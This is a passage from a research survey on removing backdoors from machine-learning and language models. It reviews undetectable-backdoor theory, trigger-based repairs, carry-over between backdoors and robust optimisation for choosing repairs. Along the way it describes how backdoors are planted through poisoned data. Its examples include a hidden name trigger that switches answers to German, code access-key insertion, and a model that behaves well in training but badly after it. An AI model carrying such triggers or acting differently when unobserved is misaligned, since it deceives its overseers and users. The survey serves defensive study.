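The last result holds even if the attacker changes the answer on just one of 2ⁿ equally likely inputs. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, so the other answers don't help to predict the correct answer on the changed input. They then obfuscate the program, rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently find the changed input. The proof assumes that one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, although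 trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense.

Defence can require little computation when a model has a readable structure. A decision tree answers by following a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, called a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them has to involve an unusually deep leaf, so the defender can reject inputs that reach such a leaf. Checking an input takes about as long as running the tree once.

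Running-time defences may have a more general advantage over repairs. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, studied inputs designed to fool models that have no planted backdoors. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed tasks that resemble text generation in that a question can have many valid answers. On these tasks, a defender who does extra computing after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every model fixed in advance with the same training budget. A repaired model is also fixed before the input arrives, so some attacks may be impossible to stop by changing weights alone.

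### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor that is impossible to detect, and compares this to washing hands without checking for germs first. The method relies on a relationship between the right answers to different questions.

Suppose a program adds numbers, with results wrapping around at some maximum, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the results. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

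Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues distinguish two ways to apply this idea to machine learning. Global mitigation produces an entire clean model, while local mitigation produces a clean answer for one input at a time. Local mitigation can be much more efficient, but it leaves the suspect model unchanged. Both methods use only the suspect model's answers, so hiding a backdoor in the weights doesn't help the attacker.

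The paper's global method is for functions of n inputs that are each +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. The method works if the correct labels are close to a function whose weights are all either zero or at least τ in absolute value. The paper calls such functions Fourier-heavy, and they include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

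1. Query the suspect model to list the parities that have large weights in it.
2. Estimate the weight of each listed parity from fresh, correctly labeled examples.
3. Build a new model from these estimates.

An attacker who keeps the suspect model accurate on average can't shift any weight by more than τ/3. The large weights therefore stay large and the missing ones stay small, so the list is the same whatever backdoor the model contains. The new model takes only this list from the old one, so the attacker has essentially no influence on the new model.

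The proof requires the suspect model to be highly accurate. For labels of +1 or −1, its error rate can be at most (τ/12)². For a decision tree with up to three questions per input, τ = 1/4, so the model can be wrong on at most one input in 2,304. The proof also requires uniformly random inputs, so it doesn't apply to photographs or sentences.

The local methods apply when the labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For a linear function, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input, extrapolates from the model's answers at those points to the input, and takes the median over many repetitions. Extrapolation magnifies errors. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the suspect model must be accurate to within about 1/61,000 of a unit on most inputs for the repaired answer to be within 1 unit of the truth. A second version magnifies errors less, but assumes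 that the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials, the magnification grows rapidly with the degree.

Randomized smoothing looks similar to the linear and polynomial methods but gives weaker protection. It averages a model's answers over inputs near the one being queried, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting that whole neighbourhood. The linear and polynomial methods query points spread over the whole range of inputs, and the attacker must leave the model accurate on most of that range for it to seem useful. The 2022 paper proved that smoothing can neutralise backdoors if the defender knows a limit on the trigger's size, and I-BAU assumes a similar limit.

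No method of this kind can beat retraining on every task. If the correct labels have no pattern, knowing the label of one input doesn't help predict the label of another, and querying the suspect model is no better than collecting new examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore have to assume something about the correct labels, though they assume nothing about the backdoor.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes a newer approach, testable sanitization, which makes no assumption about the data distribution. Someone supplies a classifier and claims that few inputs lie near its decision boundary, where a small change would alter the answer. The algorithm either rejects the classifier or returns a similar one that has this property. The drawback is that the margin of protection shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number of input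 values, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Even a defender with unlimited computing power needs some way to decide what counts as a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat. Each doctored photograph was plausible and correctly labeled, so nothing in the data distinguishes an attack from a dataset in which cats happen to wear hats.

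The attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of a backdoor-detection competition had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

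Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisoned examples look unusual in the network's hidden layers, but an attacker who knows this can make them look normal. Others assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Still others assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones, which clean-label attacks can violate.

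They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning that one more example of it changes the model's answers more than one more example of any other feature would. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and there would be no basis for a defence to single out the planted one. This assumption is reasonable for finding whatever an attacker could exploit most easily, but it is less suitable for a repair, because the strongest feature might be one that the model needs.

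### Why a usable worst case has to restrict the attacker

Suppose the uncertainty set contains one attack that survives every available repair with an ASR of 100%. If capability loss depends only on the repair, the worst-case loss of repair r is h + c × K(r). The harm h is the same for all repairs, so the minimax choice is the one that loses the least capability, which is usually to do nothing. If the defender can also discard the model, the choice depends on whether h exceeds the value of the whole model. In both cases, how well the repairs work against other attacks makes no difference. For example, with a harm of 100, a model worth 60 and two repairs that lose capability worth 1 and 5, the worst-case losses are 100 for doing nothing, 101 and 105 for the repairs, and 60 for discarding the model.

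Considering the worst case over all attacks therefore doesn't help a defender choose between repairs. The defender has to exclude some attacks, and it is best to do so based on facts about what the attacker could do.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if the rule that decides which inputs are triggers reached the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the attacker can't keep it cryptographically hidden. Since training on those examples was enough to learn the rule, a defender with as many labeled examples from the same distribution could learn it by repeating the training run.

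In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The theorem covers recovering the rule but not removing the behaviour, and the defender still needs examples of triggered inputs. But a defender who controlled the training run and knows that only labels could have been poisoned can leave the signature backdoor out of the uncertainty set.

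Other restrictions are assumptions about probability. Christiano and colleagues' game takes a worst case over functions but draws the trigger at random, so it averages over triggers as an expected-case objective does. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely triggers and the defender's method misses five. It catches a random trigger 99.5% of the time, but an attacker who can choose the trigger will use one of the five and always succeed.

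Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the data distribution, and they require the suspect model to be accurate on average. The defender can check that accuracy with a modest number of labeled examples, but has no similar way to check that an attacker's trigger was random. A defender who assumes a random trigger is therefore relying on a prior over triggers.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the case that motivated their work, a model that behaves well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. That trigger comes from the same training process as the rest of the model and is not chosen at random, so a defence that relearns the model's behaviour might relearn the bad behaviour too.

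## How is a model repaired for the attacks a defender expects?

A worst-case repair searches for the trigger that does the most damage. An expected-case repair uses sampling instead: the defender draws attacks from a prior and trains the model to behave properly under each of them. For a prior p over attacks a, the defender looks for weights that minimise

(loss on clean inputs) + Σ p(a) × (average loss on inputs altered by attack a)

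The defender can approximate the weighted average by sampling attacks instead of calculating the whole sum. At each training step, they take a clean input, draw an attack from p, add its trigger, and adjust the model's weights to bring its output closer to the answer it should give without the trigger. Over many steps, an attack with a probability of 20% supplies about 20% of the triggered examples. An attack with a probability of zero is never drawn, so the repair stops it only if training against other attacks happens to work against it too.

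Researchers who report an average attack success rate (ASR) also rely on a prior, the uniform one from the earlier comparison of repairs. Lin and colleagues' headline result for their repair, Locphylax, is an average ASR of 4.41%, the unweighted mean of nine numbers from three trigger lengths on each of three language models. The equal weights come from the experiment's layout and aren't an estimate of how often attackers use one-word or paragraph-long triggers.

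The weights hardly matter here, because the nine ASRs lie between 0% and 9.20%, so no weighted average of them can exceed 9.20%. It matters more that the backdoor has the same effect in all nine cases, putting "Aha" at the start of the answer. Lin and colleagues tested other behaviours separately, but the headline average excludes them.

### When the trigger is known

A defender who knows the trigger can put almost all of the prior on one attack. When there is only one attack to consider, the worst case and the average are the same, so minimax and the expected-case rule pick the same repair.

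The obvious repair is to insert the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to give its normal answers. Kim and colleagues compared this method, called overwrite fine-tuning, with their own, NEEDLE, which edits the weights directly:

1. Run the model on matching prompts with and without the trigger, and record the average internal activity at each layer. The difference, after a small correction and rescaling to length 1, is the backdoor direction b.
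2. Find four directions, R, that separate refusals of harmful requests from compliance with them.
3. Take u, the part of b that is perpendicular to all four refusal directions, and replace each weight matrix W that writes to the layer's output with W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².
4. Move up to the next layer, measure again, and correct any drift in the refusal directions.

The formula in step 3 gives a new matrix that writes nothing along b, because bᵀu equals ‖u‖². It also leaves what the matrix writes along the refusal directions unchanged, because u is perpendicular to them. Refusal needs this protection because the backdoor and refusal directions overlap. On one Gemma model, deleting the backdoor direction alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points, while the full method raised it by 5.8.

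The figures below are averages over six backdoors. A negative loss means that benchmark scores rose.

| Repair | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | Capability lost, Gemma | Capability lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% | 99.08% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | 65.42% | −0.77% | −2.00% |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.42% | 29.58% | −0.70% | −1.90% |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.48% | 0.72% |

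Overwrite fine-tuning did badly on average even though it used the right trigger. It reduced the insult and refusal backdoors to an ASR of 1% or less, but left the backdoors that insert an access key into code at 84% to 92%. This is probably because Kim and colleagues put the trigger into general instructions, while the access-key backdoors act on coding requests. If so, the prior was wrong about which prompts the trigger would appear in.

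NEEDLE removed the code backdoors completely. It was weaker against the backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests, which still worked 11.5% and 15.5% of the time in the two Qwen versions. The planted behaviour in this case is itself a refusal, so the direction NEEDLE has to delete lies close to the directions it protects.

### When there is one reported failure

*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single prompt and the unsafe reply it produced. The defender doesn't know whether a trigger caused the reply or the model simply failed to refuse, as models sometimes do.

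Patcher first looks for the words responsible. It holds the reply fixed and calculates, for each token of the prompt, how strongly a small change to that token would alter the probability of the reply:

S_i = ‖ gradient of −log P(reply | prompt) with respect to token i ‖

A clustering algorithm splits these scores into a high group and a low group, and Patcher treats the high group as the trigger. Between 81% and 91% of the tokens it flagged belonged to the trigger.

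Patcher then inserts the flagged tokens into 150 other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them, both with and without the tokens. A single report can't show where in a prompt the trigger has to be, so Patcher keeps the tokens in order but places them at random, which amounts to a prior over positions. Two further terms penalise changes in the model's behaviour on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger.

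Gao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five attacks and four tasks. The repair lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 91–99% to 0–5%, and task accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points. When they left out the examples with the trigger and trained only on ordinary harmful requests, the ASR stayed between 88% and 96%. When they left out the two penalties, the backdoor disappeared, but accuracy on a two-class task fell to 49%, no better than guessing.

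So almost all of the benefit comes from knowing which words to train on, and the report contains those words for only one trigger. In a test with two independent triggers, Gao and colleagues assumed that the reported prompt contained both, and they needed two rounds of repair to remove them.

A defender can still learn something from a report about triggers it doesn't contain, as this example with invented numbers shows. After receiving a report, a defender thinks the model has no backdoor with probability 95%, one backdoor with probability 4%, and two backdoors with different triggers with probability 1%. They add the suspicious phrase to several requests that the model normally refuses, and it complies with all of them. They put the chance of this result at 1% if there is no backdoor and 90% if there are one or two. To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each prior probability by the corresponding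 chance of the result, then rescale the products to add up to 100%.

| Possibility | Prior | Chance of the result | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95% | 1% | 0.0095 | 17.4% |
| One backdoor | 4% | 90% | 0.0360 | 66.1% |
| Two backdoors | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 | 16.5% |

Although the defender tested only the first trigger, the probability of a second backdoor has risen from 1% to 16.5%, because a model that someone has tampered with once is more likely to have been tampered with in other ways.

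Suppose that a working backdoor costs 100 units. A patch for the suspicious phrase costs 2 units of capability and removes that trigger completely. A broad repair, which doesn't need a trigger, costs 5 units and reduces the ASR of any backdoor to 30%. The expected losses are:

| Repair | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 82.6 |
| Patch | **3.0** | 18.5 |
| Broad repair | 6.5 | 29.8 |
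| Both | 7.3 | **12.0** |

Before the test, the patch alone is best, even though the model is probably clean. The broad repair is worth adding once the probability of a second backdoor exceeds 5/70, or about 7%, as it does after the test.

### Estimating the triggers from the training data

A defender who has the training data can try to estimate a whole distribution of triggers from it. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, do this for models that classify text. An existing detection method groups the training examples by the model's internal activity and flags small, tight groups as probably poisoned. From the flagged examples they estimate a distribution P over triggers, using words or phrases that are unusually common in them, or a recurring sentence structure. They then minimise

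clean loss + E[D(f(x), f(x+t))] + 0.1 × E[1 − cos(h(x), h(x+t))] + 0.05 × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The averages E are taken over clean texts x and triggers t drawn from P. D measures how much the model's predictions f change when the trigger is present, and the cosine term measures the change in its internal activity h. The last term keeps the weights θ near their starting values θ₀.

An older method, gradient ascent, trains the model to stop giving the attacker's label on poisoned examples. Lowering the probability of that label raises the probability of the others, so the trigger may make the model choose a different wrong label. The ASR would then be low even though the trigger still caused errors, so Chapagain and colleagues also measure accuracy on triggered text and compare it with that of a model retrained without the poison. In 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, their repair came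 closer to the retrained model's accuracy than the best competing method did.

The median share of texts that still flipped to the attacker's label was 9% when the trigger was rare words, 12% when it was a fixed phrase, and 33% when it was a sentence structure. Some of the sentence-structure flips have nothing to do with a backdoor, since rewriting a sentence can obscure its meaning, and even the retrained models classified only 74% to 81% of the rewritten texts correctly. But a sentence structure is also harder to recover from examples than a word. Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the detection step worked, so it is unknown how much of the remaining effect comes from a poor estimate of P. They warn that detection errors would distort the estimate and that the method has no guarantees for triggers outside it.

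### Practising on planted backdoors

A defender who has no trigger, no report and no training data can still invent attacks. In Locphylax, the defender first plants two backdoors in the suspect model, both of which produce the same fixed answer. An extra term in the training loss makes the model's last-layer activity more similar for the two triggers. In one test the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024", and the defender planted "Make life better" and a nonsense word, each of which made the model answer "What can I say". According to Lin and colleagues, the attacker's trigger then tends to produce the defender's answer as well. Finally, the defender trains the model to respond normally to the two planted triggers, which also stops the unknown trigger from working.

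Some evidence supports this account. Lin and colleagues switched off single attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, in the layers that mattered most to the backdoor. This reduced the success of the attacker's trigger by an average of 40% before the planting and 94% after it. The hidden backdoor apparently came to rely on the same few components as the planted ones. Locphylax also worked on a backdoor whose harmful text comes after an opening refusal. The attack failed in all 26 attempts on each of two models, though with so few attempts the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 11%.

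Li and Kim use planted backdoors to find out which weights to reset. They train several pairs of copies of the suspect model, one copy in each pair on clean data and the other on the same data plus a practice backdoor, and subtract one set of weights from the other. Whatever was already in the suspect model is in both copies and largely cancels out. They then give each channel (a small group of weights that work together) a score:

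(average size of its change) + 0.01 × (average agreement in direction between pairs)

The defender resets the highest-scoring channels and fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples. Each practice pair has a different trigger, behaviour and clean dataset, so adding pairs is like drawing more attacks from the prior. On a backdoor that makes Llama-2-7B refuse requests, the remaining attack success rate was 40.91% with one pair and 10.66% with six. Using more than five pairs made little difference, perhaps because the new practice backdoors were too similar to the earlier ones.

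Li and Kim's method did worse when other researchers tried it. In their own tests on Llama-2 models, Li and Kim got average ASRs between 1% and 26%, but Kim and colleagues measured 37.58% on Gemma and 27.75% on Qwen, with large differences between backdoors. Kim and colleagues used insult and refusal backdoors from the same families that Li and Kim had used, so unfamiliar attacks probably don't fully explain the gap. Li and Kim chose the share of weights to reset separately for each model, from 3% to 40%, and someone repairing a new model has to guess it.

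### Does removing one backdoor remove others?

Both repairs are based on the assumption that removing a known backdoor also weakens unknown ones. Bouger and colleagues tested this directly in the experiment mentioned earlier for its Llama-3.1-8B results. It covered six models, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, and eight backdoors in four pairs. One pair switches the output to French or German, one makes its tone positive or negative, one produces a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), and one changes the text to upper or lower case.

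Planting the backdoors took 50 steps of further training, with each backdoor appearing in 1% of the examples. Each removal then took 20 steps. In 1% of the removal examples, the trigger appeared in the middle of an ordinary text, which continued as if the trigger weren't there. Each removal therefore used only about 200 examples with the trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repaired model's benchmark scores stayed within a point of the compromised model's.

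Removing one backdoor often disabled others, both within its pair and in other pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors disabled the French one. Most of these effects worked in both directions. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. Their ASR stayed near 100% after other backdoors were removed, though removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did have some effect on the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or sturdier mechanism than a general behaviour does. This is a problem for defenders, because a backdoor that inserts a particular access key or web address also produces a fixed string.

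Gaperon's developers planted its French and German backdoors during the original training, before Bouger and colleagues added the other six. Removing one of the language backdoors removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, one of the six added later, also weakened the two language backdoors, and removing the language backdoors weakened the lower-case one. A defender who plants a practice backdoor and then removes it can therefore, in some cases, weaken one that has been in the model since its original training.

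Removing one backdoor sometimes removes others too. For example, removing the German backdoor might also remove the French one. To explain why, Bouger and colleagues compared what each removal changes inside the model.

1. Give the model texts containing the French trigger. For every attention head and every other main component, measure how far the German removal shifted its activity. This produces a list with one number per component.
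2. Make the same list for the removal that targeted the French backdoor itself.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the two lists.

The total is called the Cross Activation Shift Distance, and a small distance means that the German removal changed the same parts of the model by about the same amounts as the French one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the distance had an average rank correlation of 0.929 with the remaining ASR, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. The correlation was between 0.875 and 0.945 on the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 on the two Gaperon models. The ASR stayed high until the distance fell below what looked like a threshold, and then dropped sharply.

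These correlations use many training steps from only seven removals per backdoor, so they rest on fewer independent cases than the number of points suggests. Calculating the measure for the French backdoor also requires the French trigger, both to prepare the texts and to carry out the removal used for comparison. A defender can therefore use it to explain afterwards why a removal carried over, but not to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

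Bouger and colleagues caution that the models may partly have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases, because all the triggers were three words long. In one check, they changed the trigger of the positive-tone backdoor to ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-tone one. The check isn't decisive, because carry-over between these two backdoors was already weak.

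### What happens when the prior is wrong

A prior can give the wrong weights to the attacks on its list or leave out the real attack. Wrong weights do limited damage when a repair works about equally well against every listed attack. If a repair's ASRs all fall within 9 points of each other, as in the nine Locphylax cases, moving 10% of the probability from some attacks to others changes the average by less than one point. If that 10% belongs to an unlisted attack that the repair doesn't affect, the expected ASR rises from 4.41% to 0.9 × 4.41 + 0.1 × 100, or about 14%.

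Careful testing can lead a defender to leave the real attack out of the attacks they repair for. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained numbers and no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these examples alone never answered in German, so a defender who ran this test might rule them out as an attack. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

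Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned examples alone still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. The effect also appeared in other settings. In each row below, the clean examples closely resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger and the planted behaviour.

| What the trigger causes | Poisoned examples alone | With clean examples added |
|---|---|---|
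| German answers | 0% | 72.0% |
| A 19th-century persona, learned from old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, learned from examples of cheating on tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other digits as 7, in an image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned examples the trigger and the task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the planted behaviour, and it mostly links the behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

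L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The paper uses illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. This matches the experiment, where the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions.

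A defender who found those 5,000 examples might train a small model on them, see nothing wrong, and give this backdoor a probability near zero. Reading the examples wouldn't help, because they contain no German. A method that estimates triggers from suspicious data might identify the name Michael, but it couldn't reveal the name's effect. The safer test is to train on the suspicious examples together with ordinary data of the same kind.

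Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean examples in while the model was learning the poisoned ones and didn't test adding them to a finished model, so their result doesn't show that repairing a model with clean data is dangerous. They cite earlier experiments in which further training on harmless data made a misaligned model behave well on ordinary prompts, but it still behaved badly on prompts that resembled its original training. A repair that averages over ordinary prompts can therefore look successful even if the model still behaves badly on prompts like these.

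### When to trust practice on known attacks

The average result on a list of attacks is weak evidence of how well a repair works against an attack that isn't on the list. A better test is to repair the model without using one of the backdoors, then check whether that backdoor still works. Bouger and colleagues did this for every pair of their backdoors, and a defender can do the same on a copy of their own model by planting several backdoors and using only some of them in the repair.

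The number of backdoors limits what such a test can establish. If a repair removed all eight held-out backdoors, its true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that the real backdoor resembles a random draw from the same collection, but an attacker who knows which backdoors defenders practise on can choose one unlike them, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge.

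The held-out backdoors also have to differ from the practice ones in whatever ways the real one might. If the defender knows that an outside contributor could only add short texts to a fine-tuning set, varying the trigger words and the planted behaviours may be enough. For a downloaded checkpoint of unknown origin, the held-out set should also include triggers based on style or sentence structure, backdoors that output a fixed string, and backdoors planted at an earlier stage of training. Existing experiments give reasonable support for carry-over between word triggers that cause general behaviours such as switching language, but little support for carry-over when the backdoor outputs a fixed string. Hardly anyone has tested carry-over between different forms of trigger.

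## What does distributionally robust repair add between the two?

The expected-case objective relies on a single prior, and minimax ignores probabilities altogether. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts from a prior that the defender thinks is roughly right and guards against other priors near it. Write P for this reference prior over attacks and D(Q,P) for some measure of how far another distribution Q lies from it. The defender picks the repair r that minimises

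sup of E_Q[L(r,a)] over all Q with D(Q,P) ≤ ρ

Here E_Q[L(r,a)] is the average loss when attacks occur with the probabilities in Q, and "sup" means the largest value this average can reach. The defender considers every distribution within radius ρ of P, and these distributions make up the ambiguity set.

At ρ = 0, the set contains only P, which gives the expected-case objective. As ρ grows, the set includes distributions that put more probability on the attacks r handles badly, and eventually distributions that put all the probability on a single attack. The objective is then minimax, though for many measures D only over attacks that have nonzero probability under P.

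Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They also describe the optimizer's curse, a problem with the expected-case rule. Someone who picks the option that looks best under estimated probabilities tends to pick one that looks good partly because of errors in the estimate. A defender who compares dozens of published repairs under one rough prior runs this risk.

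### Kullback-Leibler balls

A common measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q,P) = Σ Q(a) log(Q(a)/P(a))

with natural logarithms. It is zero when Q equals P and infinite when Q gives any probability to an attack that has none under P.

Finding the worst Q in a KL ball looks like a search over many probabilities at once, but it reduces to a search over one number. A general theorem in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues implies that, for ρ above zero, the largest average loss equals the smallest value, over λ > 0 and λ₀, of

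λ₀ + λρ + λ E_P[exp((L(r,a) − λ₀)/λ) − 1]

Setting the derivative with respect to λ₀ to zero gives λ₀ = λ log E_P[exp(L(r,a)/λ)]. Substituting this back leaves

λρ + λ log E_P[exp(L(r,a)/λ)]

which the defender minimises over λ alone. The worst distribution is proportional to P(a) × exp(L(r,a)/λ), a form that *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) calls exponential tilting. The weight on an attack therefore rises exponentially with the damage it does, and a larger radius means a smaller λ and a steeper rise.

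We can apply this to Neural Cleanse (NC) and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), with the uniform prior as P and the ASRs that Wei and colleagues measured against seven attacks as the loss. At ρ = 0.1, the best λ for NC is about 106 percentage points. The probabilities of Blended and SIG, the two backdoors that NC missed, rise from 14.3% to about 25% each, and those of the other five attacks fall to about 10% each. This raises NC's average ASR from 29.96% to 50.6%.

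| Radius ρ | NC, largest average ASR | ANP, largest average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **29.96** | 32.84 |
| 0.019 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| 0.1 | 50.6 | **46.5** |
| 0.5 | 76.7 | **63.1** |
| 1.95 | 99.92 | **84.88** |

The last radius is just above log 7, the divergence between the uniform prior and certainty about one of the seven attacks, so its row shows the minimax scores.

NC and ANP tie at a radius of only 0.019. For NC, the worst distribution at that radius raises the combined probability of Blended and SIG from 28.6% to about 37.5%. ANP has a different worst distribution because it does worst against Blended and SSBA. DRO scores each repair under the prior least favourable to it, so the two scores in each row usually come from different priors.

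### The worst share of attacks

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is easier to interpret. The defender chooses a share s and averages the loss over the most damaging attacks that make up a share s of the probability under P. The result is the ordinary average when s = 1 and the worst-case loss when s is no larger than the probability of the most damaging attack.

CVaR is also a form of DRO. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution in which no attack is more than 1/s times as probable as it is under P. With seven equally likely attacks and s = 4/7, no attack can have a probability above 1/4, so the worst distribution puts 1/4 on each of the four most damaging ones. The results for NC and ANP are:

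| Attacks in the average | NC | ANP |
|---|---|---|
| Worst one | 99.92 | **84.88** |
| Worst two | 99.10 | **72.53** |
| Worst three | 68.57 | **61.68** |
| Worst four | **51.78** | 55.37 |
| Worst five | **41.68** | 45.27 |
| Worst six | **34.86** | 38.09 |
| All seven | **29.96** | 32.84 |

ANP is better when averaging over the worst three attacks and NC when averaging over the worst four, so the choice of repair depends on the degree of pessimism. NC fails completely against two attacks and does well against the rest, so each extra attack in the average reduces the weight of those two failures, whereas ANP's fourth-worst ASR is still 36.42%. If s can take any value, the preferred repair switches at about 51%.

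The same calculation helps choose the fallback in the two-stage plans, where the defender runs NC and then uses another repair if NC finds no trigger. ANP is the minimax choice, but fine-tuning does better over the worst two attacks, at 51.82% compared with 60.65% for ANP. ANP is the better fallback only when s is below about 20%, so the case for it depends on extreme pessimism.

For training a model, a second formula for CVaR is more convenient:

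min over α of α + E_P[max(L(r,a) − α, 0)]/s

The best α is the loss at the boundary of the worst share. Attacks with losses below α contribute nothing to the second term, so a defender can sample attacks from P, discard these and train on the rest.

### Attacks that are not on the list

Neither of these sets protects against an attack that P leaves out. Multiplying a probability of zero by 1/s still gives zero, and any distribution that includes the missing attack is infinitely far from P in KL divergence, so increasing the radius doesn't help.

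This matters even for small variations on a known attack. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that if the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball around a finite set of samples contains it with probability zero. If the defender's list includes the Blended attack at 20% strength and real attackers choose any strength between 5% and 30%, no KL ball around the list contains their distribution.

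A Wasserstein ball can contain distributions that give probability to unlisted attacks. The defender first defines a distance between attacks, d(a,a′). The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. Moving probability to an unlisted attack adds little to this distance if that attack is close to a listed one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P puts all its probability on attack A, and a repair leaves A with an ASR of 2%. Attack B, which isn't on the list, has an ASR of 90% after the repair and is at distance 0.5 from A. Another unlisted attack, C, has an ASR of 100% and is at distance 5. With a radius of 0.1, the worst distribution could move 20% of the probability to B, for an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 90 = 19.6%. Moving probability to C would use up the radius after 2%, for an average of only about 4%. The worst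 case is therefore 19.6%, while with a KL ball of any size it is 2%.

The dual formula shows the same trade-off. The largest average loss is the smallest value, over λ ≥ 0, of

λρ + E_P[sup over a′ of (L(r,a′) − λ d(a,a′))]

For each listed attack, the inner part searches for a more damaging attack nearby, with a penalty of λ per unit of distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that if the radius is at least the greatest distance between any two possibilities, the problem becomes ordinary worst-case optimization. Here, that means optimizing against the worst attack the defender can describe.

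*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) reports that Wasserstein sets gave more realistic worst cases than a divergence set in a numerical test. For backdoors, the distance is hard to choose. Pixel differences can compare two patches, but there is no agreed way to compare a patch with a warped image, or a fixed phrase with a writing style. The loss can also jump between similar attacks. NC either finds a trigger or leaves the model unchanged, so a slight change to a trigger could raise the ASR from near zero to near 100%. The defender also has to know or bound the loss from unlisted attacks, which usually means building some of them.

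A simpler approach is to set aside a probability ε for "something else". This follows the contamination model of the statistician Peter Huber, which Kuhn and colleagues relate to another kind of ambiguity set. The defender minimises

(1 − ε) × (average loss under P) + ε × (largest loss)

If the largest loss is taken over only the seven listed attacks, the choice switches from NC to ANP once ε exceeds about 16%. If "something else" includes an attack that defeats both repairs completely, the largest loss is the same for both, and NC stays ahead at every ε below 1. So including unknown attacks changes the choice only if the defender has reason to think one repair handles them better.

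### Groups of attacks

Group DRO divides the attacks into families and minimises the highest family average:

max over groups k of E[L(r,a) | a is in group k]

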